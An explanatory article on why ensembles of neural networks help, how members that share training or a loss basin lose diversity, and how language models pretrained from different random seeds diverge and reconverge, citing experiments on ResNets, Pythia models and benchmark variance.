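Copies of a network that separate late in training take less compute to train than independent runs because they share the early part of the process. They also end in the same basin, which makes them poor ensemble members according to the usual account of deep ensembles. The more of their error they share, the less an ensemble of them improves on a single copy.

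### What averaging removes

Suppose M networks each predict a number. Each network's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of M variances of σ² and M(M−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the averaged error:

σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/M)

All members share the error ρσ², and averaging cannot reduce it. The remaining (1 − ρ)σ² shrinks as 1/M. Five members leave an error of 0.84σ² at ρ = 0.8 and 0.60σ² at ρ = 0.5. No number of members at ρ = 0.8 can bring the error below 0.80σ², while two members at ρ = 0.5 already reach 0.75σ². At any correlation, five members remove 80% of the error that averaging can remove, which agrees with the finding of Ovadia and colleagues that five networks gave most of the gain.

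Language models follow the 1/M rule closely. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained 20 transformers on the same 20 million tokens of web text and averaged different numbers of them. The gap between the loss and its estimated limit shrank approximately as 1/M. Kim and colleagues found nearly the same rate.

A similar identity holds for classifiers evaluated with the Brier score. The average score of the members, minus the score of their averaged prediction, equals the variance of the predicted probabilities across members, summed over the classes. For example, the two networks that give the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have Brier scores of 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. Their averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the summed variance, 0.16 for each class. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues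 (2022) use this identity in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, although their printed equation has the sign reversed.

Accuracy has no such guarantee. With two possible labels, if two networks give the correct one a probability of 51% and a third gives it 1%, the average is 34%, so the ensemble is wrong even though two of its three members are right.

### A prediction for early and late separation

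Members that share the first part of training also share whatever errors that part has already fixed, so ρ should rise the later they separate. At the last step ρ is 1 and averaging gains nothing. Independent runs should have the lowest ρ, though still well above zero, because they learn from the same data with the same architecture. For M members of equal quality, averaging removes

σ²(1−ρ)(1 − 1/M)

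The gain should therefore fall in proportion to 1−ρ the later the networks separate. This is a prediction, and the values 0.8 and 0.5 are only illustrative.

The formula has no term for basins. Fort and colleagues' distances suggest that children's errors keep growing more alike the later the children are spawned, even once there is no barrier between them. If so, the gain should keep shrinking inside the basin. Frankle and colleagues' count of differently labelled images suggests instead that the children's predictions barely depend on when they separate, in which case the gain should stay nearly flat.

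Five ensemble members that share the first fifth of training require the compute of 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.2 full runs instead of 5, and five that share the first half require the compute of 3.

### Ensembles from a single run

Some early methods saved more than that by taking every member from one run. Lion and colleagues recount how these methods developed in *How Good is a Single Basin?*. Huang and colleagues introduced snapshot ensembles in 2017. In each training cycle, the learning rate starts high and falls along a cosine curve, and they save a copy of the network at the end. Snapshots from later cycles lay in the same basin and added little diversity, so Huang and colleagues recommended a peak learning rate high enough to move the network out of its basin. Fast geometric ensembling, which Garipov and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses much shorter cycles and deliberately stays where the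 loss is low.

The two methods thus rest on opposite views of whether a run has to leave its basin, and the view behind snapshot ensembles became the common one. In January 2026, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* still treated distinct solutions, rather than variations around one, as a requirement for any efficient ensemble.

### Five members in one basin

Lion and colleagues tested how good an ensemble can be if all its members stay in one basin. They trained ensembles of five networks, using a ResNet-20 and a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. To check that the members share a basin, they drew 50 random mixtures of all five sets of weights, a stricter test than mixing pairs, and compared each mixture's accuracy with the members' accuracies averaged in the same proportions. For deep ensembles of ResNet-20s, the mixtures were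 54 to 72 percentage points less accurate than that average.

Their main construction follows Frankle and colleagues' stability result. They trained one network for 10 to 40 epochs, depending on the task, and then trained five copies to the end with different data orders. The shared epochs made up 9% to 23% of each member's training. Mixtures of the resulting ResNet-20s were within a point of their members, so all five lay in one basin.

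For a second single-basin ensemble, they trained one ResNet-20 normally, then held the learning rate constant at a low value and saved checkpoints at regular intervals, using as much compute as a deep ensemble. The ensemble of these checkpoints reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10, 75.0% on CIFAR-100 and 58.4% on Tiny ImageNet, slightly below the ensembles of copies on all three datasets.

The last column of the table is for a further construction, distillation, which the next paragraphs explain.

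| Network and data | One network | Deep ensemble | Copies from a shared start | Distilled into one basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 78.2% | 75.9% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-20, Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 62.9% | 59.8% | 62.6% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 54.9% | 59.9% | 57.8% | 58.7% |
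| Transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 35.6% | 44.1% | 39.5% | 42.3% |

The copies from a shared start gained 49% to 72% as much from averaging as the independent networks did. An ensemble built inside one basin therefore keeps much of the benefit, but loses about half of it on the harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, Lion and colleagues also varied the epoch at which the copies separate. Later separation made the members' predictions more alike and the ensemble less accurate, as the variance formula predicts.

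They then asked whether a basin contains a better ensemble that ordinary training fails to find. Distillation trains a *student* network to reproduce the predicted probabilities of a *teacher*. They started each student from the same partly trained network and gave each one a different member of a finished deep ensemble as its teacher. The student minimises

β × (usual loss on the labels) + (1−β) τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

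with β = 0.2. Both networks' outputs are first divided by τ = 3, which spreads their probabilities over more classes. With β = 1 there is no teacher, and the method reduces to the copies from a shared start.

The distilled ResNet-20s stayed in one basin and came within 0.6 points of the deep ensembles. They also performed about as well as the deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The transformers, which were weak classifiers to begin with, were 0.6 to 1.7 points behind.

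### Where the distilled ensembles gain

The accuracy of the individual members shows where this improvement comes from. For the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100:

| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 73.4% | 78.2% | 4.7 |
| Copies from a shared start | 73.5% | 75.9% | 2.4 |
| Distilled into one basin | 75.3% | 77.6% | 2.2 |
| Deep ensemble, also distilled | 75.2% | 78.4% | 3.2 |

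Distillation made each member almost two points better and left the gain from averaging where it was. The pattern on Tiny ImageNet is the same. So the distilled ensemble catches up mostly through better members, and there is little sign in these numbers that the members became more diverse. (Accuracy is an imperfect guide here, because better members leave fewer mistakes for averaging to correct.)

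Distillation can improve a network just by smoothing its training targets, so Lion and colleagues also distilled the deep ensemble as a control (last row). If smoothing were the whole effect, the deep ensemble should have improved as much, but it gained only 0.3 points. They conclude that the students picked up knowledge from the other basins.

These results show that an accurate ensemble does not have to span several basins. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that ordinary training from a shared start finds members that are too alike. The recipe that closed the gap saves no training, because it needs a complete multi-basin ensemble as its teacher. Fort and colleagues had found that samples around a single solution make poor ensemble members. Lion and colleagues see no contradiction, because those samples started from a finished network, while their own copies separated as soon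 as training became stable.

### A smooth loss of diversity

All of the single-basin members above also shared part of their training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the basin from the effect of the shared epochs. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the second effect directly. For small language models that branch after a fraction b/T of the training budget, they recorded how much averaging lowers the loss, and compared this with the same figure for independent runs. The share of the benefit that late branching destroys is approximately

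0.857 (b/T)^0.445

By this formula, members lose 8% of the benefit if they share 0.5% of training, 34% if they share 12.5%, and 63% if they share 50%. The formula must be wrong at the end of the range, because it gives a loss of 86% for members that share all of training, and they should lose 100%. Over most of the range, it supports the variance argument. The benefit falls fastest over the first few percent of shared training, and there is no point where members suddenly become useless.

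For the ResNet-20 ensembles, which shared 9%, 21% and 23% of their training, the formula predicts that 70%, 57% and 55% of the benefit remains. The measured shares were 72%, 51% and 54%. This match is surprisingly close, given that the formula describes the loss of language models and the measurements are accuracy gains of image classifiers. The vision transformers kept 49% to 63% of the benefit, less than the roughly 70% predicted.

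Ensemble members that share even more of their weights are even less diverse. LoRA fine-tuning leaves a pretrained model's weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, so ensembles need very few computing resources. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that pairs of such models differed a quarter to half as much as pairs whose weights were all fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

### One larger network instead

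Deep ensembles outperform their individual members, but the same compute could go into one larger network. Abe and colleagues compared the two options using 215 networks from earlier studies of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, plus 13 architectures that they trained five times each.

One argument for ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which would warn a user that the prediction is unreliable. Abe and colleagues defined the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty is then the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions, summed over the classes. For the two networks that predict 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. The variance was higher on unfamiliar images. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, it was nearly the same for familiar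 and unfamiliar ones, so the single networks already provided most of the warning.

They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that is harder for networks trained on the original. Ensembling and widening also tended to help on the same images. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

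A network's accuracy on ordinary test images predicts its accuracy on shifted ones quite well. Ensembles followed the same relationship as single networks, so they were more robust only to the extent that they were more accurate on ordinary images. This also held for log-loss, Brier score and calibration, and for ensembles that mixed architectures. It weakens Fort and colleagues' explanation of why ensembles do well on corrupted images, since a single network with equal accuracy on ordinary images does about as well.

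*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this result for a simplified network whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values while only the last layer learns. If every member has more features than training examples and training uses no regularisation, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance between members then measures how far a finite network is from that limit. But training such a model is a convex problem with no separate basins, so the theorem does not show what happens when runs diverge as they learn their features.

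A single network that matches an ensemble's performance may also be much larger than the ensemble. Dern and colleagues describe the wide network in the comparison above as four times the width of a ResNet-18, so it would have about 16 times as many weights as one member and four times as many as the whole ensemble. Abe and colleagues accept that ensembling reliably improves a network, that training an equally good single network is not always straightforward, and that the choice may depend on the available compute.

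One example of that choice comes from tabular data, where models predict one column of a table from the others. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports on an ensemble of eight copies of the model TabICLv2, each pretrained from scratch for 27.5% of the official number of steps. The ensemble was rated 1552 and the official single model 1575, a difference within the margin of error. The eight copies used 2.2 times as many steps in total, but training them in parallel takes about 0.37 times as long as training the official model.

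### When more diversity makes an ensemble worse

If the gain grows with 1−ρ, one might train the members to disagree. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tried this on 574 ensembles by adding a term to the loss that rewards or penalises disagreement between members. The result depended on the size of the networks:

| Networks | Effect of rewarding disagreement | Effect of penalising disagreement |
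|---|---|---|
| Small (ResNet-8, LeNet) | better in 73% of 86 ensembles | worse in 56% of 82 |
| Large (such as ResNet-18) | worse in 61% of 134, no clear change in 29% | as good or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, three ResNet-18s with ordinary training reached 71.5% accuracy together. A strong reward for disagreement lowered this to 70.2%.

This happens because large classifiers are right and confident on most images, where disagreement can only hurt. Suppose four members each give the correct label 99% probability. If training pushes one of them to 50%, the average drops to 87% and the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.14. The reward would be useful if it affected only the mistakes, but the training procedure cannot identify them in advance on test data. Abe and colleagues found that most of the predictions on which members newly disagreed would have been correct anyway. Models that predict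 an unbounded number avoid this problem because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Large ensembles of such models did benefit from the reward.

Mixing architectures can also add diversity without making the members worse. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, the mixed ones were slightly better. Over more than 1,000 ensembles, though, the best consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. This is consistent with the variance formula. Five members with ρ = 0.8 give a lower ensemble variance than five with ρ = 0.5 if their individual variance is 30% lower, since 0.7 × 0.84 is 0.59, compared with 0.60. Different random seeds are useful because they lower ρ without making any member worse.

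### Replies from language models

Whether an ensemble of language models outperforms a single larger model depends heavily on the amount of training text. Ensembles do better when text is scarce and models pass over it many times. Yang and colleagues trained four models of 85 million weights on 100 million tokens and compared them with one model twice as wide, which has as many weights as the four combined. The ensemble's loss was lower by 0.16. Across six model sizes, ensembles had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than wider or deeper single models. However, they used no weight decay, and large models overfit badly without it when text repeats, so the single models may have been weaker than necessary.

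Kim and colleagues removed that weakness. With 200 million tokens, they tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs separately for each model size, and used up to about 30 times the usual weight decay. From the trend over four sizes, they estimated the loss that an infinitely large single model would reach:

| Recipe | Estimated limit of the loss |
|---|---|
| Single model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
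| Ensemble of models with 300 million weights | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ensemble with ever larger members | 3.17 |

These limits are extrapolations, and Kim and colleagues advise treating them as rough. One comparison depends less on extrapolation: an ensemble of three actual models, each with 300 million weights, did better than the estimated limit for single models. Member size still matters, since ensembles of models half as large never reached that limit.

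The best training settings for an ensemble differ from those for a single model. The members of the best ensemble trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model of the same size, with half the weight decay, and so overfitted more. One such member had a loss of 3.71, against 3.57 for the best single model, but an ensemble of eight reached 3.32. In this case worse, more varied members made a better ensemble, the reverse of what Abe and colleagues found for large image classifiers. Their explanation fits both results if language models are less often certain of the right answer, which leaves more room for useful disagreement.

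Joint training does not give the same benefit. Kim and colleagues trained ten models together as one large model, which did only 0.02 better than a single member. They point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which the data contain several features, each sufficient for most examples, and each independently trained model learns only some of them.

A single model can also retain most of the benefit. One with 300 million weights, trained on text generated by the eight-member ensemble, reached a loss of 3.36, which keeps 83% of the improvement. Ensembling also helped with further training of Meta's Llama 3.2, which has three billion weights, on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The eight copies needed less text but processed more tokens in total, because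 each made four passes over it.

When training text is plentiful, a larger single language model still tends to have a lower loss than an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs and triples of models with one model of the same total size or the same training cost, and most of the ensembles had the higher loss. They argue that ensembles will overtake single models beyond some size if current trends continue. The part of the loss that averaging removes shrinks slowly as models grow, in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, while the rest of the reducible loss shrinks faster. The gap did narrow with size, and some ensembles were already ahead on specialised data such as chess games and formal proofs, but the crossover on ordinary text remains an extrapolation. Rewarding disagreement between members did not bring it closer, because the members'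 own losses rose by nearly as much as the gain from averaging.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

An ensemble of five networks has to run all five for every prediction. Averaging their weights produces one network that takes no more computation to run than a single member, and it can perform about as well as the ensemble if the members are in the same basin. If the network's output is nearly linear in its weights across the whole region between the members, as with a frozen kernel, averaging the weights gives about the same predictions as averaging the outputs. Weight averaging fails when the members are in different basins. In the toy example, the solutions w = +1 and w = −1 average to w = 0, the top of the hump.

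In the ResNet-20 experiments in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, mixtures of independent networks were up to 72 points worse than the networks themselves. Reordering the neurons to match all five networks at once still left the mixtures 15 to 45 points worse. Mixtures of checkpoints saved at a constant learning rate, however, were 1.5 to 3.3 points better than the checkpoints. This agrees with the idea behind *stochastic weight averaging*, a 2018 method that averages weights from late in a training run. Such weights often lie near the edge of a basin, and their average is closer to the middle.

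Whether separately trained networks share a basin also depends on their data. Hepburn and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, with the same SGD noise but different data. Each copy trained on half of a dataset, sometimes with different label proportions, or on satellite images taken at different wavelengths. This difference alone could push the copies into separate basins. Larger batches or a lower learning rate partly prevented this, although large batches tend to give worse networks.

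Networks in one basin share more of their mistakes, so an ensemble of them can correct fewer. If one network labels a dog a horse and another labels it a cat, further members can outvote both, but if both label it a cat, the ensemble makes the same mistake. Hepburn and colleagues therefore describe a choice between a few connected networks that take little compute to obtain and many independent ones that correct each other better.

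Kim and colleagues tried weight averaging both on language models trained from scratch and on the copies of Llama, which all started from the same pretrained weights. Averaging the weights of four models trained from scratch gave 35% on three multiple-choice benchmarks, about chance, while averaging the predictions of four models gave 59% to 64%. Averaging the weights of eight Llama copies gave 41.3% on the mathematics benchmarks, slightly better than the 40.6% from averaging their predictions, and took an eighth of the computation per answer.

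## Language models pretrained from different seeds

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list and usually trains on the same images for many epochs. A language model predicts the next token, often with several reasonable options, and in ordinary pretraining it trains on each text about once. Experiments with nudged copies and ensembles show that language models diverge too, but compare them at only a few points in training. Tracking the differences from beginning to end requires several complete runs with many saved checkpoints.

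Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released such a collection, *PolyPythias*, which extends the openly available Pythia family of language models. They trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, so with the original run there are ten seeds per size. Each run takes 143,000 steps on a dataset of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed sets both the starting weights and how the program packs documents into training sequences, so differences between seeds mix two sources of randomness. Kim and colleagues found that each source alone gives nearly the full spread in loss.

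### The distance between next-token predictions

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten seeds at each size. They ran the models on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. At each position, they compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the models' distributions after the same context are p and q, it is

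KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_w p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

where the sum runs over all tokens w. The divergence is large when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over all positions and all pairs of seeds. They call the negative of this average "convergence", so a higher line on their plots means that the models are more alike.

Earlier studies correlated the probabilities that two models gave to the actual next tokens, but this correlation can mislead. Two untrained models make nearly the same predictions because both spread their probability almost evenly, yet their correlation is close to zero because the small deviations from evenness are random. Conversely, two models can rank all tokens in the same order and correlate almost perfectly even though one is much more confident. KL divergence is small in the first case and larger in the second, and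 unlike raw disagreement, it takes confidence into account.

### Four phases

The divergence between seeds does not change steadily during training:

| Phase | Steps | Predictions | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | almost equal probability for every token | nearly constant |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | overall token frequencies, whatever the context | falls quickly |
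| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | begin to depend on the context | rises quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | depend increasingly on the context | falls slowly in larger models, stays about level in the smallest |

The models become alike in the second phase because they are all learning that some tokens are much more common than others in the training text, and these frequencies are practically the same for every seed. Once the models start to use context, they have many more things to learn, and separate runs learn them differently.

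*In-context learning* improves at about the start of the last phase. Fehlauer and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it sees 400 preceding tokens instead of 50. Earlier work had linked this ability to *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will come next. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and much else in the models is changing then too.

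The boundaries between phases could be off by a factor of about two in either direction, because Fehlauer and colleagues examined checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, again doubling each time. The whole sequence up to step 2,000 takes 1.4% of training.

They found broadly the same phases on BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The MultiBERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, also diverged and then slowly reconverged. The released MultiBERT checkpoints skip from step 0 to step 20,000, so they cannot show the two earliest phases.

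### Moving apart while improving

The loss of the Pythia models falls throughout training, so each model keeps getting closer to the true distribution of the text, even during the phase in which the models diverge from one another.

This is possible because the models start with similar predictions that are far from the true probabilities. Suppose only four words can come next, with true probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. Two untrained models give each word 25%, so their loss is 1.39 and the KL divergence between them is zero. After some training, one model predicts 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, while the other predicts 30%, 50%, 10% and 10%. Both now have a loss of 1.22, close to the lowest possible value of 1.19, but the divergence has risen to 0.10.

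The same example shows why models that keep improving must eventually reconverge. Half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so two models can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the truth. At the start, each model in the example is 0.3 from the truth, so they could be up to 0.6 apart, but the distance between them is 0. Later, each is 0.1 from the truth and they are 0.2 apart, the maximum possible. Any further improvement in both models must bring them closer together.

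A small model doesn't get close to the true distribution, so small models trained from different seeds can stay different. This fits the finding that the smallest Pythia models ended training about as far apart as they began. Small models can also lose accuracy during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy on test questions fell for every size except 410 million weights, and most sharply for the smallest.

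### The words on which seeds differ

The average does not show the large differences between tokens. Until about step 256, the divergence is similar in every context because the models hardly use the context yet. After that, it varies widely between contexts.

Frequent tokens stay fairly similar across seeds, while rare ones diverge strongly and can end up further apart than they were before training. Function words such as "the", "of" and "she" end up with more similar predictions than nouns, adjectives and verbs. Because function words are also more frequent, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included both word class and frequency, and it supported both results. Among content words, verbs converged more over training than nouns.

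Models trained from different seeds make similar predictions for tokens that a finished model predicts easily. In a list of individual tokens, the divergence was only 0.013 at "ptions", which can complete a word such as "options" and which the preceding letters probably almost determine, but 2.87 at "LEY", a fragment in capitals. However, predictions for moderately hard tokens diverged about as much as those for very hard ones.

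### The learning rate during the early phases

The learning rate in these runs starts very low and rises early in training, which is also when similarity changes fastest. The near-standstill up to step 16 may simply reflect tiny updates. With a different warm-up, the later phases might also start at other times or look less sharp. The nudging experiments make this more plausible, since a longer warm-up made image classifiers more stable, and the effect of a nudge in a small language model closely followed the learning rate.

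Warm-up does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that the three smallest model sizes differed in how similar their runs from different seeds became, even though they used the same learning rates. The models with 160 million and 410 million weights used other learning rates, so some of the apparent advantage of larger models could come from the learning rate rather than their size.

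Van der Wal and colleagues identified only two outliers among the fifty runs in the collection, both at the largest size, 410 million weights. These two runs had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average and sudden spikes in loss. One of them is among the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used, so it is in four of the ten pairs at that size. An unusual run probably increases the average divergence, so the 410-million-weight models may reconverge somewhat more than the results suggest.

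### Agreement on test questions

Van der Wal and colleagues compared models trained from different seeds by their answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement with one reference seed peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.7 means that two models give the same answer to 78% of the questions, and 0.5 means 63%.

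They also compared each model's answers with those of its own final version. Agreement was about 0.5 at step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then rose. At step 10,000, a model's answers were about as similar to those of a model trained from another seed as to those it would give at the end of its own training.

By this measure, the seeds also become less alike after an early peak, but they do not reconverge. This is possibly because kappa, like raw disagreement, ignores confidence, so the models' probabilities can move closer together while their answers still differ. The peak also comes later than in the KL measurements. The models start to give non-random answers only around step 1,000, so their agreement could hardly peak much earlier.

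### Benchmark scores of larger models

The largest Pythia model trained from several seeds has 410 million weights. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with seven billion weights (7B) on 210 billion tokens each. The models read the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each benchmark, the table gives the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over 21 checkpoints, and the margin of error from testing one model on a limited number of questions.

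| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | 95% margin for one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| MMLU (exam questions), choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, scoring the text of each answer | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 8.30 |
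| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 3.98 |

The margin describes how much the score would change with different questions. The standard deviation describes how much it changes between runs on the same questions, so it is more relevant for comparing two training recipes on one benchmark. It is usually much smaller than the margin.

Models pretrained from different seeds can have similar scores and still answer many questions differently. Jordan's formula for image classifiers converts the variance of accuracy into the share of items that one run gets right and another gets wrong. If the formula also holds for these language models, that share is about 9% on both HellaSwag and COPA, although COPA scores vary ten times as much. COPA has only 100 questions, so chance differences average out less.

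For the version of MMLU where the model chooses a letter, the formula gives 91%, which is impossible because two models with 26% accuracy can split on at most 52% of the questions. The formula assumes that runs vary independently from one question to the next. But a model that is mostly guessing may prefer one letter throughout, which would raise or lower its score on many questions at once. Scoring the text of the answers instead of the letters lowers the estimate to a plausible 14%.

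A smaller model trained on less text varied more across seeds. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 points on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. On two tasks that depend on retrieving facts from a document, the differences reached 8 and 9 points. The variation remained large when only the starting weights differed. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable, as they were for the 7B models.

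These swings can't be compared directly with the standard deviations in the table. If a swing is the gap between the best and worst of eight runs, it is typically almost three times the standard deviation, so a 4-point swing corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. That is more than the 7B models showed on most benchmarks with over a thousand questions. But the two sets of models also differ in training data, training length and many of the tasks they were tested on, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to size.

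Allen-Zhu wanted to compare network designs, and the variation is a serious obstacle to that. Improvements of around 2 points on such benchmarks, which researchers might credit to a new design, can come from the seed alone. The same problem appears at 3 billion weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three models trained by the standard recipe with different seeds differed by up to 1.6 points on BLiMP.

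### Divergence in outputs and barriers in weight space

The sharp divergence between steps 256 and 2,000 resembles the early period in which image classifiers settle into a basin, but the experiments measure different things. It is therefore a coincidence that Frankle and colleagues also found their ResNet-20 stable to SGD noise at step 2,000.

A loss barrier depends on the networks between two sets of weights, while KL divergence depends only on the two networks' predictions. The Pythia models also start from different weights, so they never split from a single network. Their predictions become more alike between steps 16 and 256, even though the models never have the same weights. To learn when a language model's basin becomes fixed, researchers would have to run the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues on language models.

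Speck and Shepard compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Along the straight line between two models' weights, the loss rose from about 3.2 at the ends to about 8.1 in the middle. Yet the models' internal signals had nearly the same structure, with a CKA similarity between 0.88 and 0.99 in every layer, where 1 is the maximum. CKA ignores rotations of the signals, so it can be high even when individual units don't match. When Speck and Shepard compared the same individual units in two models, the typical similarity was zero.

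They conclude that the two models compute nearly the same function in rotated coordinates. This may overstate how closely their predictions match, since models with similar internal signals can still choose differently between close alternatives. But it suggests that much of the barrier comes from the difference in coordinates.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tested this by removing the difference in coordinates. They rotated the space in which a model's layers exchange signals, reordered its attention heads and hidden neurons, and changed the matrices inside each head, all without altering the model's predictions. They first matched the two models' weights, then adjusted the rotations and matrices of both models to lower the loss at random points on the line between them. The table gives the barriers in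 loss between independently trained Pythia models:

| Number of weights | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |

These results are more favourable to the single-basin conjecture than those of Tran and colleagues, whose matching left a barrier between transformers trained on large text collections. A barrier of 0.18 is small, but it still means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about a sixth. Li and Shen's method also searches much more intensively, since it uses the loss along the line as its training signal.

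### Differences that survive further training

Training a pretrained language model to follow instructions can change it less than pretraining it from a different seed. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute their attention over the tokens of 850 documents. Agreement was 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and 0.82 between two Pythia models of the same size with different seeds. The second comparison used longer stretches of text, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

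Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models with one billion weights refuse nearly the same requests if they share a pretraining run, but agree less if they come from separate runs on the same data, even when those runs use the same seed.

### Whether the differences shrink with scale

The most direct evidence is that the Pythia models reconverged slowly, though larger ones did so faster. This evidence covers only a thirtyfold range of sizes and is subject to the complication about learning rates. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide a second estimate from ensembles, in which the benefit of averaging shrank slowly as models grew. That benefit depends on how much the models' predictions differ. At the rates they found, making a model ten times as large would reduce the benefit by only 17% to 37%, so differences between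 seeds would remain substantial in much larger models.

Before matching, the barriers also fall with size in the Pythia models, by about half between 14 million and one billion weights. They barely change in vision transformers, where Li and Shen measured 6.58 for a small model and 6.47 for a large one. After matching, the barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of almost the same size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and optimisation matter as well as scale.

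Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B models would allow a better test because they were trained with the same recipe and data order. But the published comparison covers benchmark scores, not next-token distributions, and van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the checkpoints were not publicly available.
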